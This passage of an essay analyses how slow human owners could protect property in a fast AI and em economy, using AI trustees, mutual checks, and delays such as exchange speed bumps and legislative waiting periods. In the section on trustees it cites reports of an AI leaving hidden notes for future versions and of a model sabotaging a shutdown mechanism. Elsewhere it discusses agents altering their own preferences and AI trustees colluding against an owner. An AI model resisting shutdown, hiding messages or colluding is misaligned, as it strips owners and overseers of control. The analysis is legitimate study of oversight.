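Hadfield and Koh compare this difficulty to the one that makes contracts incomplete. They describe a model in which "AI clones" search for partners on people's behalf. Each clone can consider unlimited candidates but represents its human slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on enough traits, people do better by meeting two candidates themselves. Money is simpler than choosing a partner, and a trustee could probably guess what the woman would want done about the currency. The buyer's offer is harder because it trades wealth against legal protection, and she may never have thought about how much of one she would give up for the other.

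The trustee could ask her. If she answered each question within a day, it could ask about 30 a month, or one every 2.8 subjective years. That would be fast enough for the currency, but the buyer wouldn't wait 2.7 subjective years for a reply.

### Loyalty over subjective centuries

If the trustee had a 0.5% risk of turning disloyal per subjective year, matching Trammell's estimate of the yearly risk for human institutions, there would be a 34% chance that it turned disloyal before its first report. For a 90% chance that it stayed loyal through a thirty-year retirement, the risk would have to be about one in 285,000 per subjective year.

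AI trustees might come much closer to unwavering loyalty than human ones do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy the text unchanged, and that AI could let a regime copy its supporters' values in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as a danger, because a dictator could then have followers who never waver. The same technique could give a pensioner an equally loyal trustee.

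But a trustee that learns on the job changes. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent might even change its own preferences to serve its present goals. A loyal trustee might make itself more ruthless to get the woman better terms, and she would then have a ruthless trustee. Catalini and colleagues treat keeping an AI aligned with people's wishes as continuing maintenance. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight, like the woman's one evening or so a month, is enough only while the gap between what agents can do and what people can check stays below a certain size. Beyond that, alignment decays unless people find better ways to steer the agents.

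The owner could restart her trustee from a saved copy every subjective month, or every 44 calendar minutes, so that no version had long to change. Each version would depend on notes from earlier ones, and drift could build up in the notes instead. If each version left one page, there would be 12,000 pages after a calendar year. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future versions of itself. They also cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off, which suggests that a trustee might resist being dismissed.

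### A copy of the owner

An em copied from the owner would misunderstand her less at first, because it would remember her whole life. But it would quickly come to resemble her less. At k = 1,000, it would be 2.7 years older than her after one day and 83 years older after a month. It would have friends she had never met, and it would need 83 subjective minutes to hear a grandchild's five-second sentence.

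The copy might also feel that the money was its own, because it would remember earning it but have to manage it for somebody else. The owner could promise the copy a share, or run fresh copies for short tasks, though each new copy would need to catch up on events since the scan. Nobody can make an em yet, so an AI trustee is the more realistic choice for people alive now.

Either kind of delegate needs hardware. A full-time delegate at k = 1,000 works for about 8.8 million subjective hours per calendar year, which would cost about $88,000 at one cent per subjective hour. Many owners could afford one only by sharing it, as members of a pension fund do, and a shared delegate couldn't follow each member's wishes on an offer like the buyer's. A cheaper delegate could sleep until a notice arrived, but it would miss anything that happened without a notice.

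### Several delegates who check one another

The woman can't check 83 years of work herself, so she needs another fast delegate to check the trustee. She might appoint three trustees and require all of them to sign any payment from the trust. If each had an independent 0.5% risk of turning disloyal per subjective year, the chance that all three were disloyal after a month would be only 4%. But the chance that at least one was disloyal would be 71%, and a single disloyal trustee could block every payment, including hers. If two signatures were enough, the chance that disloyal trustees controlled the money would be 27%, not much better than the 34% for a single trustee.

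Replacing disloyal trustees quickly would help far more. If the trustees checked each other every subjective year, and the loyal ones restored any disloyal one from a saved copy, a theft would require all three to become disloyal in the same subjective year. The chance of that happening during a thirty-year retirement is about 0.4%.

This figure assumes that the three trustees are corrupted independently. If there were also a one in 10,000 chance per subjective year of something corrupting all three at once, such as a flaw in their shared training data, the chance of losing everything over thirty years would be 95%. Trustees from different developers would be safer, but they could still learn to cooperate against her. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing programs in repeated experiments have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and that there is evidence of the same behaviour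 at German petrol stations after 2017. Setting petrol prices is very different from guarding a trust, but three trustees who dealt with each other for centuries would have plenty of time to learn to cooperate. Restarting them often would erase some of that learning.

The woman would have to check something herself, however many delegates she hired. She could confirm that money reached her human bank account and compare the trustees' list of her assets with a public register that none of them controlled.

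### How much of the gap a loyal delegate removes

If a delegate stayed loyal, most of the speed gap would disappear. The delegate would have six subjective years to meet a 53-hour deadline for suing, and eleven subjective months to oppose a tax that an em legislature passed in a working day. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a landlord whose delegate was as fast as her tenant would get half the gain from a deal instead of about 0.1%.

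Delegates could bargain better than their owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two AI negotiators could share secrets, agree on a deal and then forget everything except its terms. Hadfield and Koh write that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and that AI would make this easy to arrange. If both sides sent such negotiators, they might fail to reach deals that both wanted.

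MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more general form of this optimism, in which people need only make sure superintelligent AI is aligned and can then leave their other problems to it. They accept this for some problems, such as finding new drugs, where searching by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster. But they give several reasons why other decisions can't wait, and most of these reasons apply to property.

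Trouble may come before good AI delegates are available. People who want power could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or company, and they would then control any superintelligence built later. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has been in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Early laws on whether an AI may hold property in trust, or vote a human's shares, could last as long. Treaties and new institutions may still take years to negotiate, even with very good advice, because people have to agree to them.

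Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree now to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to agree. Similarly, fast agents have more reason to promise to respect human property while they still need human courts, land or customers.

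Finally, good delegates may not be available to everyone. If only AI companies and a few governments had the best ones, an ordinary owner's delegate might be outmatched as badly as she would be herself. A delegate at k = 1,000 would be 1,000 times slower than rivals at k = 1,000,000, the same ratio as between the owner and her delegate.

### Delays on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have tried making the fast side wait, though on a much smaller scale. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) lists exchanges with "speed bumps", or deliberate delays in handling orders. IEX, an American exchange, has delayed everyone by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) since October 2013. In September 2015, TSX Alpha in Toronto began holding orders that would trade immediately for a random one to three milliseconds. The delay gives sellers a chance to update an old price before a faster trader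 buys at it.

Delays on stock exchanges have had mixed results. When IEX became a national exchange, it added stocks in alphabetical order of their symbols, which allowed a comparison between stocks with and without the delay. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) found that trading costs fell on average. But NYSE (2019) announced that, to improve the market on one of its exchanges, it would remove a 350-microsecond delay it had introduced there in 2017. Fast traders can also move to an exchange with no delay, so prices may improve on one exchange and get worse on another.

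In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a larger change, in which exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Exchanges now handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If ten equally fast traders see the same news and one of them has an old price on offer, there is a 90% chance that one of the other nine trades at that price before that trader can change it. Under the proposal, arriving a microsecond earlier would no longer help, so traders would have to compete on price. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that such auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely.

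Taiwan's stock exchange provides the best test, because it held auctions every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea, partly to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, which began at about the same time. After the switch, traders who posted prices lost more to better-informed or faster traders. Trading costs rose for frequently traded stocks but hardly changed for the others. Prices became more accurate by some measures and less accurate by others.

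Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch, reporting that the number of shares on offer at a given moment more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities makes money from fast trading, so it has an interest in the answer. The comparison with South Korea makes the study by Indriawan and colleagues more convincing, though one exchange's experience in the first months of a pandemic can't settle the question.

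Exchanges can also halt trading. The best-known success is the five-second pause that ended the worst of the 2010 Flash Crash, but a halt also blocks people with good reasons to trade. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports that Taiwan shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they couldn't rebalance their portfolios during a sell-off. Analysts warned that prices might now swing further.

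These delays are far too short for a human to use. They mainly put fast machines on more equal terms with each other, and even at k = 1,000, 350 microseconds is only a third of a subjective second. An auction held once a day would help a slow owner more, because she could send her order at breakfast and get the same price as everyone else without having to race. It would not protect her from trading with people who knew more than she did, since the fast traders would still have had 2.7 subjective years to work out what the shares were worth.

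### Waiting periods before a vote takes effect

There is less evidence about waiting periods for votes. Notice before the vote didn't protect Beanstalk's users. A wait after the vote, combined with a power to cancel like the one Compound's users added, would therefore probably protect owners better.

Such a rule could make the ems' speed work in the owners' favor. Suppose a law to seize human property takes effect 90 calendar days after an em legislature passes it, and any later majority can repeal it before then. At k = 1,000, the law's supporters would have to stay in power for almost 250 subjective years. If they had a 2% chance of losing their majority each subjective year, the chance that they would last that long is about 0.7%.

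They could try again, though. If a new hostile majority came to power once per subjective century, there would be 300 attempts during a thirty-year retirement, with an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. Doubling the wait to 180 days would reduce that chance to 1.4%, because each majority would have to survive for twice as long. The calculation assumes that majorities don't become more secure with time and that none can abolish the waiting period first.

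### What waiting costs, and why fast parties leave

Ems would have good reason to resent these rules. At k = 1,000, a 90-day wait lasts longer than two em careers, so nobody who voted for a law would still be working when it took effect. Late payments would also be expensive for the recipients, because savings double every month.

Businesses and market operators therefore have a reason to avoid delays when they can. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose after Taiwan dropped its auctions. Exchanges earn more when volume rises, which helps explain why few have adopted Budish and colleagues' proposal. In 2021 Cboe was the only American operator with permission to run such auctions, and it planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges alongside continuous trading.

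Whole cities could compete in the same way. If waiting rules made one city's economy grow 10% more slowly than a rival's in Hanson's scenario, it would double 10.8 times in a year instead of 12. If the two cities started at the same size, the slower one would be less than half as large as its rival after one year and about 8% as large after three. People who owned property only in the slower city would be better protected against sudden seizure but would suffer far more dilution.

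A delay is harder to avoid when it applies to something the fast side needs. If legal ownership of a company depended on a human register that recorded transfers only once a day, ems could trade promises to deliver its shares thousands of times between updates, but nobody could take the owner's title before the next one. The delay would protect the owner only while the ems still cared what the register recorded.

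### A 60 to 90 day wait in AI development

A delay could also apply earlier, to the development of faster and more capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included speed limits among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the details quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time.

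Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the shortest proposed wait, 60 days, would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the same group's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

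Critics want AI development slowed much more than Anthropic plans. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. A delay that binds only some developers gives the others a chance to get ahead, which is the exchanges' problem on a larger scale.

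A four-month wait would help property owners mainly by leaving time to pass laws and set up trusts before fast agents ran the economy. It would not slow agents already at work.

### Fast delegates with a slow lock

Delegates and delays help with different losses, and neither does much against open force.

| Possible loss | With a loyal fast delegate | With a calendar delay |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines and expired offers | Mostly prevented | Prevented wherever the delay applies |
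| Theft or neglect by a manager | Easier to detect, unless the delegate is the thief | Easier to stop, if the owner notices in time |
| A hostile change in the law | Quickly opposed, but with no extra votes | Possible to repeal before it takes effect |
| Seizure by force | Little protection | No protection if the attackers ignore the rule |
| Dilution | Reduced by early investment in new companies | Possibly worse, because of slower growth |

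An owner could combine delegation and delay by letting a delegate act quickly on decisions she can reverse and requiring a delay for those she can't. The retired woman's trustee might trade freely within the trust but need her signature to pay out more than 2% of its value in a calendar month. Her signature would take effect only after a week, in case somebody had tricked her. A disloyal trustee could then take 2% before its next report. Growth at Hanson's monthly doubling rate would make up that loss in less than a day.

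The trustee could still get around the lock by buying worthless assets from an accomplice at a high price, because a purchase isn't a payout. The owner would need a second delegate who could check prices and block purchases. She would also need a register outside the trustee's control to enforce the 2% limit, and the fast agents would have to keep accepting that register's authority.
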